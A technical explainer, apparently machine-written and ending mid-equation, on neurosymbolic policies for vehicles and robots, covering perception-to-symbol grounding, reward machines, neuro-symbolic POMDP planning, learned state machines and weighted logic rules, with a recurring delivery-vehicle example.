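# Neurosymbolic policies: neural perception, symbolic state tracking, and how the split between learned and hand-specified parts affects safety

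## What is a neurosymbolic policy, and which of its parts can be learned or written by hand?

A neurosymbolic policy chooses actions by combining a neural network with a part that works on explicit, named symbols. The neural network, whose numerical parameters are adjusted by training, turns raw input such as camera images into named facts, such as "the light is red" or "a pedestrian is on the crossing". The symbolic part keeps track of the situation and picks the action. Researchers build these policies for robots, simulated vehicles and video games. They are part of a wider field, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, rules and other human-readable knowledge.

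Safety is a large part of the appeal of neurosymbolic policies, because people can read, dispute and change a written rule such as "if the light is red, stop". They can't find that rule among a neural network's millions of numbers. But the written rule takes effect only when another component detects that the light is red. The policy's safety therefore depends on which components people write by hand, which they train on data, and how each kind fails.

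### Policies, observations and rewards

At each time step *t*, a robot or vehicle receives an observation *oₜ*, such as a camera image, and takes an action *aₜ*. Its history *hₜ* is the sequence *o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ*. A policy, written π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*), gives the probability of each possible action for each possible history. The simplest policies use only the latest observation.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward *rₜ*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of *r₁* + γ*r₂* + γ²*r₃* + …, where γ is at most 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less.

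Partial observability means that the policy receives only an observation *oₜ*, which leaves out some part of the world's true state *sₜ* that matters for its choice. For example, a driver may be stuck behind a truck that blocks the view of the traffic light.

### A delivery vehicle with one camera

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small simulated world that makes a good running example. A vehicle must drive along a road, cross a junction with a traffic light, collect a package and return home through the same junction. It can drive forwards, drive backwards, wait or make a U-turn. The light cycles through green, yellow and red. Green and red last for random lengths of time, while yellow is a warning that lasts one step. The vehicle receives a reward of 1 for collecting the package and another for bringing it home.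 If it runs a red light, it receives a penalty, but only when it gets home.

The awkward detail is the camera, which faces only forward. A vehicle that enters the junction in reverse has no view of the light.

The vehicle needs to remember earlier events. When it is on the far side of the junction, pointing towards home, the camera shows a road and a traffic light. If the package is aboard, the vehicle should carry on home, and if not, it should turn round and fetch it. The image can be identical in both cases, so no policy that uses only the current image can get both right. The final reward also depends on whether the vehicle ran a red light earlier in the trip, which the camera no longer shows when the vehicle gets home.

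The task requires the vehicle to remember only two yes-or-no facts, whether the package is aboard and whether the vehicle has run a red light, so there are four possible situations. With memory, the vehicle can always tell whether the package is aboard. It can tell whether it has run a red light only if its camera was facing the light when it crossed. If it crossed in reverse, even a perfect recording of every image doesn't show what colour the light was at that moment.

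### One network or several stages

The most direct design is a single network from pixels to actions. In robotics, the current form of this is the vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) credit these models with major progress but object that many of them offer few ways to express or audit what a robot must not do. To give a single network a memory, engineers usually make it recurrent, so that it carries a list of numbers forward from step to step. Training determines what those numbers represent. One of them might track the package, but finding out which one would take research.

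A policy built in stages goes from image to action through intermediate results that people can read. Perception turns the image into facts, a state tracker uses those facts to update its description of the situation, and an action selector chooses the action.

Li and colleagues tried both designs on the delivery vehicle. The single recurrent network made little progress on this task or the others they tested, while their best staged design performed about as well as a comparison vehicle that was given the true facts. The comparison was not quite even, because the perception in the staged designs had already been trained on 2,000 labeled episodes of random driving, about 103,000 steps, and the single network had no such labels. The result supports combining structure with labels in a toy world, but it is weak evidence about a network trained on a large company's driving data.

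### Propositions, labelling functions and grounding

The facts that pass from perception to the later stages are propositions: statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "light-is-red". The component that determines which of them hold is the labelling function. Formally it takes one step of the world, made up of the state before, the action and the state after, and returns the set of propositions true of that step:

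*L*(*sₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*, *sₜ*) ⊆ {all propositions in the vocabulary}

For a step in which the vehicle enters the junction on red, *L* returns the set containing "ran-red-light".

This definition assumes access to the true state, which no real vehicle has. A working system needs an estimate of *L* that takes images as input. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, mentions external sensors, handcrafted heuristics and training on data as ways to get one. It also lists slush on the lens, glare from the sun and a truck blocking the view as things that make the estimate less accurate.

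Grounding is the link between a symbol and what it is meant to name. Rules do not supply this link. If a programmer renames "light-is-red" to "q17" everywhere in the code, the program runs exactly as before, so the symbol's connection to actual lamps must come from somewhere else. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compared the difficulty to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unexplained characters. Harnad proposed attaching the elementary symbols to learned detectors. To use the word "horse" properly, for example, a system needs a detector for the sensory features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys.

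It is tempting to think that a good name does the job. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, trace the temptation to ordinary logic programming, where names and meanings match because the programmer makes them match. Training a network offers no such assurance. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its network learns both symbols only from whether the car stopped correctly. The network can switch on "red-light" for pedestrians too, and every stop will still be correct. (Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.)

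Neurosymbolic policies grew out of the hope that neural networks could supply the grounding that classical AI lacked. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) begins the history with John McCarthy's programme to express common sense in logic, which ran into incomplete knowledge, assertions that are only sometimes true, and the volume of sensory data. Harnad's (1990) hybrid of networks and symbols was one response. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with a neural part that turns pixels into symbols and a symbolic part that selects actions. Harnad might not have recognised this as the same proposal, because the 1990 paper explicitly rejects the free-standing symbolic module that most staged policies have.

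### The five choices

Five parts of a neurosymbolic policy can be learned or written by hand: the vocabulary, the perception that fills it in, the state tracker, the action selector and the safety check.

A person usually chooses the policy's **vocabulary**, the set of propositions it can use. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, the task designer defines the terms for both environment features and actions. Garnelo and colleagues instead had their system learn its symbols, arguing that hand-made ones get their meaning from the designer and cannot adapt to an unfamiliar environment. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, on 5,000 random scenes from a simple game. Their system then grouped objects by how similarly they activated the network, and created a new group for any object that matched no existing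 one. The researchers still set by hand how much two objects of the same type could differ.

**Perception.** Writing a labelling function by hand is tedious, and Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that the user has to do it again for every environment and task. They replace it with formulas that read the observation directly, which presumably suits coordinates and speeds better than pixels. For images, designers nearly always train a network, but correct labels to train it on are hard to get. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the environment cannot supply the truth of every proposition in each state, and uses known constraints among the propositions, such as that a light cannot be red and green at once, to help fill in what is missing. Designers can also use an existing model. Li and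 colleagues showed pictures of the delivery world to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and asked it for the colour of the vehicle's cell. With no training on the task, it did nearly as well as their custom network.

A hand-written **state tracker** is a state machine, which consists of a short list of situations and rules for which propositions move the vehicle from one to another. If the machine also specifies rewards, researchers call it a reward machine. A learned state tracker is a recurrent network trained on histories labelled with the true situation. Mixtures are common. To decide whether objects in consecutive frames were the same, Garnelo and colleagues used a weighted sum of three scores: how close the objects were, how plausible the change of type was, and how similar their numbers of neighbours were. They learned the probabilities of type changes from data and chose the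 weights by hand.

A hand-written **action selector** is a set of rules of the form "take action *a* if facts *f₁* to *fₙ* all hold". *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule "pick up a key if it is the same colour as the door" for a game of locked doors. That rule only guides a learner towards promising actions, so the final selector is partly written and partly learned. A fully learned selector is a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, that takes the tracked situation as input.

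The last component is the **safety check**, often called a shield, which blocks an action before the machine carries it out. Wickramarachchi and colleagues describe a robot that drives screws into car parts. Its planner looks up the maximum torque for the hole's thread size and material, 0.6 newton-metres in their example, and rejects any plan that doesn't stay below it. They also propose lowering this limit to 0.55 if screws keep going in crooked and a human expert approves the change. It is hard to say whether the new limit would count as learned or written by hand.

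Here is the delivery vehicle with all five parts filled in twice. Both designs are illustrations.

| Part | Mostly written by hand | Mostly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A person lists the propositions: light-is-green, light-is-red, ran-red-light, package-collected, at-home | An autoencoder groups what appears in road images, and a person names the groups afterwards |
| Perception | A colour threshold on the pixels where the lamp should be, plus a position sensor | A neural network trained on road images |
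| State tracker | A state machine with the four situations described above | A recurrent network, trained on labelled trips, that gives a probability for each of the four situations |
| Action selector | Rules such as "package aboard, facing home, light green: drive forward" | A neural network trained by reinforcement |
| Safety check | Block any move into the junction unless the camera shows green now | Block any move that a trained network rates as more than 1% likely to run a red light |

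Both columns mix learning with choices made by hand. Whoever wrote the colour threshold probably tuned it by looking at pictures, which is a form of learning from data, and in the other column a person still chose the images, the reward and the 1%. The vehicle that Li and colleagues tested falls in between, with a hand-written vocabulary, trained perception, a trained action selector and a tracker that varied between experiments. Nothing in it blocks an action, so the penalty is the only deterrent.

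The hand-written safety check always forbids reversing through the junction, because the camera then faces away from the light and never shows green. The learned check allows it whenever the estimated risk is below the cut-off. That estimate must be based on something other than the light's current colour, such as how often the light was red during the training trips.

### Two expectations

People who favour explicit symbols expect them to make behaviour auditable. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that explicit links from what a system perceives to what it knows let people trace a decision back through its intermediate steps, which helps both regulators and engineers. In the screw-driving robot, for example, each fact carries a source and a degree of confidence. The screw's M3 thread comes from a vision model, with a confidence of 0.70, and the hole's M3 thread comes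 from the design files, with a confidence of 1.00. If the robot ruins a part, an investigator can see which fact was wrong and where it came from. The planner can also decline to act on a fact with low confidence. A single network that maps pixels to movements offers nothing comparable. However, Wickramarachchi and colleagues present this as a design with a worked illustration and report no measurements. They also say that the guarantee holds "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions".

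Sceptics question those assumptions. They argue that using symbols doesn't remove uncertainty but moves it into perception and the choice of vocabulary. Even a perfectly verified rule about red lights helps only if perception correctly reports that the light is red. And if the designer never thought of a police officer waving traffic through, the vehicle has no proposition for it, and checking the existing rules won't reveal the omission. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that guarantees come from deduction on fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rule sets to deduce from. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that there are limits in principle, as well as in practice, to specifying correct behaviour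 through software, data and rules.

Belle and Marcus consider neurosymbolic methods the most promising path to trustworthy AI, but they warn that a trained network may violate the knowledge its designers put into its training and may learn properties they did not intend.

The optimists and the sceptics contradict each other less than it first appears, because they are mostly talking about different components. The optimists are describing the tracker, the rules and the check, whose workings a person can read, while the sceptics are concerned with whatever supplies the input to those parts. They can both be right about the same vehicle. For example, its log may show that it applied the rule for green lights exactly as written, but did so on wrong input, because the light was red.

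## How does a neural network feed a state machine?

The state tracker sits between the camera's reading of the traffic light and the vehicle's next move. A popular hand-written tracker is the reward machine, which also specifies the reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box that returns a number, even though in most applications somebody had to write the program that computes it. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) proposed writing that program as a state machine and letting the training algorithm read it.

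Some of these machines are tiny. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office, which takes two states. The robot earns nothing in the first state. Picking up the mail moves the machine to the second state, where the robot earns a reward for reaching the office.

### The definition

Li and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨*U*, *u₁*, *F*, *AP*, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

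- *U* is a finite set of states, and *u₁* is the state in which every run starts.
- *F* is a set of terminal states, which end the task.
- *AP* is the list of propositions.
- δᵤ(*u*, σ) gives the next state, for each current state *u* and each set σ of propositions that hold.
- δᵣ(*u*, σ) gives the reward for that step.

Suppose action *aₜ* takes the world from *sₜ* to *sₜ₊₁*. The labelling function *L* determines which propositions hold, and the machine does the rest:

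σₜ = *L*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*)

*rₜ* = δᵣ(*uₜ*, σₜ)

*uₜ₊₁* = δᵤ(*uₜ*, σₜ)

The neural network appears only in the top line, as an estimate of *L*. The other two lines are table lookups, and σₜ is the only information they receive from the image.

*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) uses a variant in which δᵣ assigns a whole reward function to each state. The reward can then depend on details that no proposition captures, such as the distance driven.

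Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but like all finite state machines they can only count up to a fixed limit. A machine can require three packages by having a state for each, but it can't require the vehicle to bring back as many packages as it took out if that number has no upper bound.

### The delivery vehicle's machine

The delivery task needs three propositions: package-collected, ran-red-light and at-home. Four of the machine's states are the vehicle's four possible situations: empty or loaded, with a clean record or without. A fifth, "delivered", is terminal. With *c* as the penalty for running the light, the rules are short:

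- On package-collected, "empty" becomes "loaded" and the reward is 1.
- On ran-red-light, "clean" becomes "ran red" and the reward is 0.
- On at-home, if the vehicle is loaded, the task ends. The reward is 1 with a clean record and 1 − *c* otherwise.
- In all other cases the state stays the same and the reward is 0.

Here is a trip on which perception gets everything right and the driving does not.

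| Moment | Propositions that hold | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the junction on green | none | empty, clean | empty, clean | 0 |
| Reaches the package | package-collected | empty, clean | loaded, clean | 1 |
| Makes a U-turn | none | loaded, clean | loaded, clean | 0 |
| Enters the junction on red | ran-red-light | loaded, clean | loaded, ran red | 0 |
| Arrives home | at-home | loaded, ran red | delivered | 1 − *c* |

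The loss of *c* on arrival comes entirely from the machine's state.

Three propositions can combine in eight ways, so δᵤ needs 4 × 8 = 32 entries. Some entries cover combinations that the road layout rules out, such as collecting the package and arriving home in the same step. The designer still has to fill in those entries, because the network may output these combinations by mistake.

### Why the state can replace the history

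A decision problem is Markov, or memoryless, if the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward. Here the world state *sₜ* and the action are not enough, because the same arrival at home can earn 1 or 1 − *c*.

The pairs (*sₜ*, *uₜ*) form an ordinary Markov decision process because the next pair and the reward depend on nothing earlier than time *t*. The physics of the world determines *sₜ₊₁*, or the probability of each possible *sₜ₊₁*, from *sₜ* and *aₜ*. The labelling function then computes σₜ from *sₜ*, *aₜ* and *sₜ₊₁*, and the machine computes *rₜ* and *uₜ₊₁* from *uₜ* and σₜ. Such a process has an optimal policy that uses only the present state, which here means a policy of the form π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *uₜ*).

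With four possible actions, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, action sequences of length 20, and the machine sorts them all into just five states. The algorithm can also learn more from each drive. If the vehicle arrives home empty with a clean record, the algorithm can look up the reward the same arrival would have received in the other states: 1 if loaded with a clean record, 1 − *c* if loaded after running the light, and nothing if empty. Toro Icarte and Klassen call this counterfactual reasoning. In their experiments, methods that used the machine's structure in this and similar ways needed less experience and ended with better policies.

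The argument assumes that the policy has access to both *s* and *u*, but a vehicle with one forward-facing camera has access to neither. Li and colleagues therefore give the policy the history and a belief ũₜ, which assigns a probability to each machine state. The policy becomes π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*, ũₜ). They prove that the problem is then equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is the pair (*s*, *u*). They also prove that access to the true propositions can affect optimal behaviour only when the vehicle can't observe the full state. When the vehicle reverses through the junction, for example, a truthful ran-red-light signal would supply information that the camera missed.

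### Reward, memory or both

The machine specifies a reward and it keeps a memory, and an engineer can use it for one purpose without the other.

If the state machine only specifies the reward, it runs only during training, and the policy has to develop its own memory, for example in a recurrent network. After training, the engineer can delete the machine without changing how the vehicle drives. Anyone who reads the machine learns what the designer rewarded, which may differ from what the vehicle does.

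If the machine serves as memory, the policy needs its state before every action. The vehicle therefore has to carry the perception network and the transition function δᵤ, but not the reward function δᵣ. The reward used in training might not have come from the machine, since a person could have scored each trip instead.

Li and colleagues use the machine for both. Their vehicle needs the true rewards, and therefore the true propositions that determine them, only during training. On the road it needs perception, a tracker and the policy. In one of their designs, the vehicle doesn't even need δᵤ on the road, because the tracker is a network trained to imitate the state machine, which is used only to label the training trips with the correct states.

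### When the state changes what the network perceives

In a reward machine, information flows from perception to the state and never back. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, describe a model that allows both directions, the neuro-symbolic POMDP. The agent has a local state *loc*, from a finite list, and a percept *per*, the network's latest output. The environment's state *s*ᴱ is a list of real numbers, such as coordinates. One cycle runs as follows:

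1. The policy picks an action *a*.
2. A symbolic rule updates the local state to *loc′*, using only *loc*, *per* and *a*. The rule may include chance, with probabilities that the designer writes down.
3. The environment moves to a new state *s*ᴱ′.
4. The network computes the new percept, *per′* = *obs*(*loc′*, *s*ᴱ′).

Because *loc′* is an input to the last step, the agent's situation can affect what it perceives. For example, a car might switch to a more accurate sensor as it nears its parking spot.

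In one example, an aircraft collision avoidance system issues one of nine advisories every second, from "clear of conflict" to a steep climb or descent. Its inputs are the difference in altitude between two aircraft, its own aircraft's climb rate and the time left until the two lose horizontal separation. The system contains nine small neural networks, and the previous advisory determines which one computes the next advisory. The local state stores the previous advisory and a trust level from 1 to 4, which rises when the aircraft complies and falls half the time when it doesn't. A bad advisory therefore misguides the aircraft and also affects which network is used in the next second.

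### Cutting the input space into polyhedra

Yan and colleagues use a property of the networks to plan in such a model, even though its environment has infinitely many states. They illustrate this property with a car park.

The car park is a 4-by-4 square. A network takes the car's two coordinates and outputs which of 16 grid cells the car is in. It has one hidden layer of 14 ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore switches on or off along a straight line. Between those lines, the scores for the 16 cells are linear functions of the coordinates, so the places where two cells tie for the highest score also lie on straight lines. The positions that the network assigns to a given cell therefore form one or more polygons, or polyhedra if there are more than two inputs. A perfect network would give 16 squares,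 but Yan and colleagues found that the trained network gives 62 polygons.

A planner can use this map to interpret the network's readings. If the network outputs cell (2, 3), the car must be somewhere in the polygons that belong to that output. The planner keeps a belief over those positions, and after each move and new reading it drops the ones that no longer fit.

The planner's aim is to find, for each agent state *s*ᴬ = (*loc*, *per*) and belief *b*, the highest expected total of discounted rewards, *V*. This value satisfies the Bellman equation:

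*V*(*s*ᴬ, *b*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*ᴬ, *b*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*ᴬ′ | *s*ᴬ, *b*, *a*) *V*(*s*ᴬ′, *b′*) ]

Here *R* is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next agent states, and *b′* is the updated belief. Value iteration starts with a guess for *V*, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeats.

In a continuous space *V* might take a shape that no computer can store. Yan and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, every round of value iteration produces a *V* of this form:

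*V*(*s*ᴬ, *b*) = max over α in Γ of ∫ α(*s*ᴬ, *s*ᴱ) *b*(*s*ᴱ) d*s*ᴱ

Γ is a finite set of functions α, each constant on each of finitely many polyhedra. Each α represents a plan and gives that plan's value from each polyhedron. A belief's value is the highest average value that any of these plans achieves under that belief. To update an α, the algorithm moves each polyhedron to where the action takes it and cuts it wherever the percept or the later value changes. It then carries the cuts back to the starting position, so that one calculation covers every point in a piece.

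One condition is that rewards are constant within each region. Another is that the motion keeps straight edges straight, and a related system for horizontal collision avoidance does not meet this second condition.

The exact method doesn't scale, because the number of α-functions, which assign a value to each state, grows exponentially. The practical version, NS-HSVI, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the starting belief and tightens both until the gap is smaller than a chosen ε. The resulting policy is provably within ε of the best possible. For an 8-by-8 car park with four obstacles and five possible starting positions, this took 1,337 seconds, and the final bounds were 343.5970 and 343.5974.

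That is impressively tight, but it applies only to the reward as written. When the penalty for hitting the obstacle in the smaller car park was 1,000, the computed policy accepted a possible collision because later rewards for parking made up for it. When the penalty was 5,000, the policy kept clear of the obstacle. The reward for parking also depends on whether the network *perceives* the car to be in the right cell, while the penalty depends on where the car really is. An optimal policy could therefore stop the car just outside the true cell if the network's crooked border includes that spot. In the aircraft example, the reward includes a penalty for near-collisions but nothing for following the advisories. With 15 accelerations to choose from, the computed policies followed the advisories a third of the time in two runs and never in two others.

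These networks have two or three inputs and about 15 hidden neurons, whereas a camera image has thousands of pixels. The model also assumes that the same position always produces the same percept, so it leaves out conditions such as glare and slush that can change the percept. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Using written rules to train the network

Hand-written transition rules can also help train the network that feeds them. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) does this for small grid games. The network turns an image into degrees of truth between 0 and 1 for propositions such as "the agent is in cell (1, 2)". A person writes the rules, which have no learned parameters. For example, if the agent is in cell (1, 2), it moves right, and there is no wall in cell (1, 3), it will be in cell (1, 3) at the next step.

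Nobody labels the individual images. The rules predict the next frame's propositions from the current frame's, and training penalises any mismatch with the network's output for the next frame. The rest of the training signal comes from written constraints and a few yes-or-no labels per game, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. The network could easily satisfy the constraints by detecting no agent anywhere, so the researchers had to prevent this.

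On two games, the method recognised the propositions much more accurately than either a purely neural alternative or another neurosymbolic one. But it requires complete, correct rules for a deterministic world that is always in full view, conditions that hold in a grid game but not on a road.

### Machines learned from data

When nobody can write the rules by hand, an algorithm may be able to learn them from data. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) presents a way to learn reward machines even when the labels are noisy. Such methods usually start from propositions that a person has named, though other methods don't need named propositions.

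*Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Hernandez Cano, Perroni-Scharf and colleagues, 2025) presents Structured World Modeling for Policy Optimization (SWMPO). In the paper's example, a robot operates on land and in water, where the same motor command has different effects. SWMPO uses such differences to divide the robot's world into modes. It works from raw, non-image sensor readings, without labels showing which mode the robot is in.

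SWMPO first uses existing recordings to learn a set of neural building blocks, each of which models how the robot moves in one mode. When the robot enters a new environment, the system collects some data there and reuses the blocks to build a state machine whose states are modes. Finally, it trains a policy by reinforcement learning, using the resulting model as a simulator. Unlike a reward machine, this state machine predicts what the world will do. Hernandez Cano and colleagues leave explicit use of the machine's structure in policy optimisation to future work.

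Experiments in simulated environments tested how well SWMPO uses old recordings to build a machine for a new environment, and whether that machine is accurate enough to train a policy in. The measure of error was the Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If the true sequence of modes is land, water, land and the machine gives land, land, the distance is 1. The paper concludes that SWMPO matched or beat the state of the art but still needs testing in more realistic settings.

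Before SWMPO, *CHARDA* (2017) recovered modes from continuous measurements of behaviour, but it chose each mode's equations from templates supplied in advance. SWMPO's neural blocks remove the need for templates, but they do not produce equations that a person could read.

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents ENAP, a method for learning a robot arm's state machine from demonstrations. The learned states have no names. An image network turns each camera frame and arm position into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists, and each group becomes a symbol. A recurrent network then summarises the history of symbols and actions up to each moment.

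Pan and colleagues turned these summaries into states by adapting L*, a classic algorithm for learning state machines. L* relies on a theorem that two histories belong to the same state exactly when every possible continuation has the same outcome after both. ENAP uses a looser test. It starts with a single state, the beginning of a demonstration, and finds what came next in all similar moments. Any next moment that is too different from the existing states becomes a new state, and the process repeats until it finds no more. Each transition stores the average action the demonstrators took, and another neural network adds a correction based on the current image.

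On a real robot, ENAP, which has 23 million parameters, stacked Lego bricks in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for a fine-tuned vision-language-action model with 3.4 billion parameters. The real-robot percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so there were probably 17 trials per task. The results in simulation are more mixed. ENAP scored 63% at inserting a peg, against 53% for the best alternative, but its 76% at stacking two cubes was a statistical tie with 74%. ENAP's cube-stacking score rose to 99% when it used the image network of a policy that had already mastered the task, so the quality of the perception evidently mattered more than the choice between a state machine and a single network.

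### What does an unnamed state mean?

The states in Pan and colleagues' diagrams have names such as "Align" and "Insert". A GPT language model wrote these names afterwards from typical examples of each cluster, and the robot never uses them. There is also no single correct set of states. Different image networks led to different machines for the same task, and the result is sensitive to settings such as how similar two moments must be to count as the same.

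A learned state has meaning in the sense that it groups histories the algorithm treated as having the same future. Here, "future" means whatever the algorithm had to predict, which was the next action and the next symbol for ENAP and how the robot moves for SWMPO.

Suppose an algorithm of either kind learned a state machine from recordings of the delivery vehicle. Having the package aboard changes where the driver goes next, so a machine fitted to actions would probably have separate states for "loaded" and "empty". Having run a red light doesn't change how the vehicle handles, and most drivers would still continue home. A machine fitted to actions or motion would therefore merge the histories with and without the violation into one state. The algorithm would need to keep them separate only if it also had to predict the penalty.

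An experiment in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives some idea of how much meaning an outsider can recover. A language model received sequences of actions and observations from several small environments, with no names, descriptions or rewards, and was asked to describe what was there. It recovered the structure in every environment. For Minesweeper it received only strings of 13 binary digits and 16 numbered actions, and in two of three runs it found a conserved quantity in the digits, such as exactly four ones at all times. Meaning was harder to recover, and the model did so where the dynamics revealed it, as with a key and a door. The researchers judged the answers qualitatively. Only one environment, which they had implemented themselves, helps to rule out that the model remembered the games from training.

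A system can learn what a key is for when the key opens a door. Running a red light usually doesn't change what the vehicle does or records next, so the state "ran red" would have to come from a person who already knew it mattered, or from a reward that depends on it.

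## How does a policy act on a list of objects, using rules or a transformer?

The delivery vehicle's state machine can work with three propositions because its world contains one package, one traffic light and one home. On a real street, the number of objects varies. A proposition such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing" doesn't distinguish one pedestrian from four, or someone stepping off the kerb from someone stepping onto it. Many policies for driving, robotics and games therefore take a list of objects as input, with one entry for each object detected.

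### What an entry holds

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving policy that represents each nearby vehicle with an entry of only six numbers: its speed, two coordinates relative to the policy's own car, its heading, and the width and length of a box around it. PlanT ignored pedestrians and stop signs. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adds entries for both, and for traffic lights, emergency vehicles and roadworks. A traffic light appears as a box at the line where the car has to stop.

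A person chooses these classes, and the policy gets no information about anything outside them. PlanT 2.0, for example, has no class for fences. On some simulated country roads, where oncoming cars drift into its lane, it repeatedly hit the roadside fence while making room for them. The rule-based driver it had learned to imitate had access to the fences' locations and gave the oncoming cars less space.

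### Matching objects from frame to frame

To work out an object's speed from images, the system has to know which box in the last frame showed the same object. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, set out the usual procedure:

1. A neural network draws boxes around the objects in the new frame, and the tracker drops boxes with low confidence.
2. For each object it already knows, the tracker predicts where the box should be now, usually by assuming constant velocity. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate position and speed from noisy measurements.
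3. The tracker scores each pair of predicted box *A* and detected box *B* by their overlap: IoU = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*).
4. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the best total score, and the tracker rejects any pair whose overlap is too small.
5. A leftover detection starts a provisional track, which becomes an object after enough frames. A leftover track survives for a limited number of frames.

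Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If a box 4 units wide and 2 high is 1 unit to the side of its predicted position, the overlap is 6 and the combined area is 10, so the score is 0.6.

Step 4 considers all the pairs together because choosing the best single match first can leave another object unmatched. Suppose car *A* overlaps detection 1 by 0.6 and detection 2 by 0.5, while car *B* overlaps detection 1 by 0.5 and detection 2 barely at all. Matching *A* with 1 first leaves *B* without a match. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs *A* with 2 and *B* with 1, for a total overlap of 1.0.

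The detector is learned, but people set the limits in steps 1, 4 and 5, and these limits affect safety. Requiring more frames before a track counts removes phantom objects but delays the appearance of a child who has just run into the road. In the version that *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) gives, a counter records how many frames in a row the tracker has missed an object. At the limit, the tracker deletes the object. A pedestrian who then emerges from behind a truck gets a new entry with no history. (In 2018 an Uber test car that repeatedly discarded a pedestrian's movement history hit and killed her.)

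Some newer systems use a network to match objects across frames. The robot policy in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation ?* (2025) represents the scene as a set of learned vectors called slots, and uses the slots from one frame as the starting point for the next. This removes the need to tune overlap limits, but also leaves no explicit limits to inspect.

### Why an ordinary network can't simply read the list

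An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, so one built for ten objects with six numbers each cannot accept an eleventh. It also treats the same objects in a different order as a different input, and ten objects can be listed in 3,628,800 orders.

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues trained game-playing policies on object lists, then shuffled the lists without changing the scenes. Shuffling reduced a fixed-size network's performance by 85% to 93% but had essentially no effect on the performance of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

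### Weighted rules

Logic rules avoid both problems by using variables. The condition "some object is an enemy and is close to the agent" works for one enemy or five, listed in any order. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, which learns policies made of such rules.

In GetOut, one of its test games, a character must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One of the learned rules is:

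0.574: jump(X) :- closeby(O1, O2), type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy)

The rule means "jump if an enemy is close to you". Each condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1, and NUDGE multiplies these degrees together. For "closeby", a function computes the degree from the distance between the two objects. If both objects' types are certain and "closeby" is 0.8, the product is 0.8. When several enemies are present, NUDGE uses a smooth version of the maximum, so the closest one largely determines the result. It then multiplies by the rule's weight, so the rule contributes 0.574 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46 to the score for jumping. Finally, a softmax turns the scores of all actions into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weight of 0.574 is not the probability of jumping.

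NUDGE needs candidate rules before it can weight them, and the number of possible rules explodes as objects and relations multiply. It narrows the search with a neural agent that can already play the game. The search starts from very general rules, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy", and adds one condition at a time. Each new rule *R* gets a score:

score(*R*) = (1/*N*) Σ π_neural(*s*) · π_R(*s*)

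The sum runs over recorded game states *s*. The dot product compares the neural agent's action probabilities with those of a policy that has *R* as its only rule, and it is large when both favour the same action. *N* measures how often the rule's conditions hold, which keeps vague rules from scoring highly just because they apply almost everywhere. The search keeps the best few rules, extends them and repeats.

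The weights start at random, and reinforcement learning adjusts them. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward *v*(*s*) from each state. After each action *a*, NUDGE calculates how much better things went than the critic expected and changes the weights *W* accordingly:

δ = *r* + γ*v*(*s′*) − *v*(*s*)

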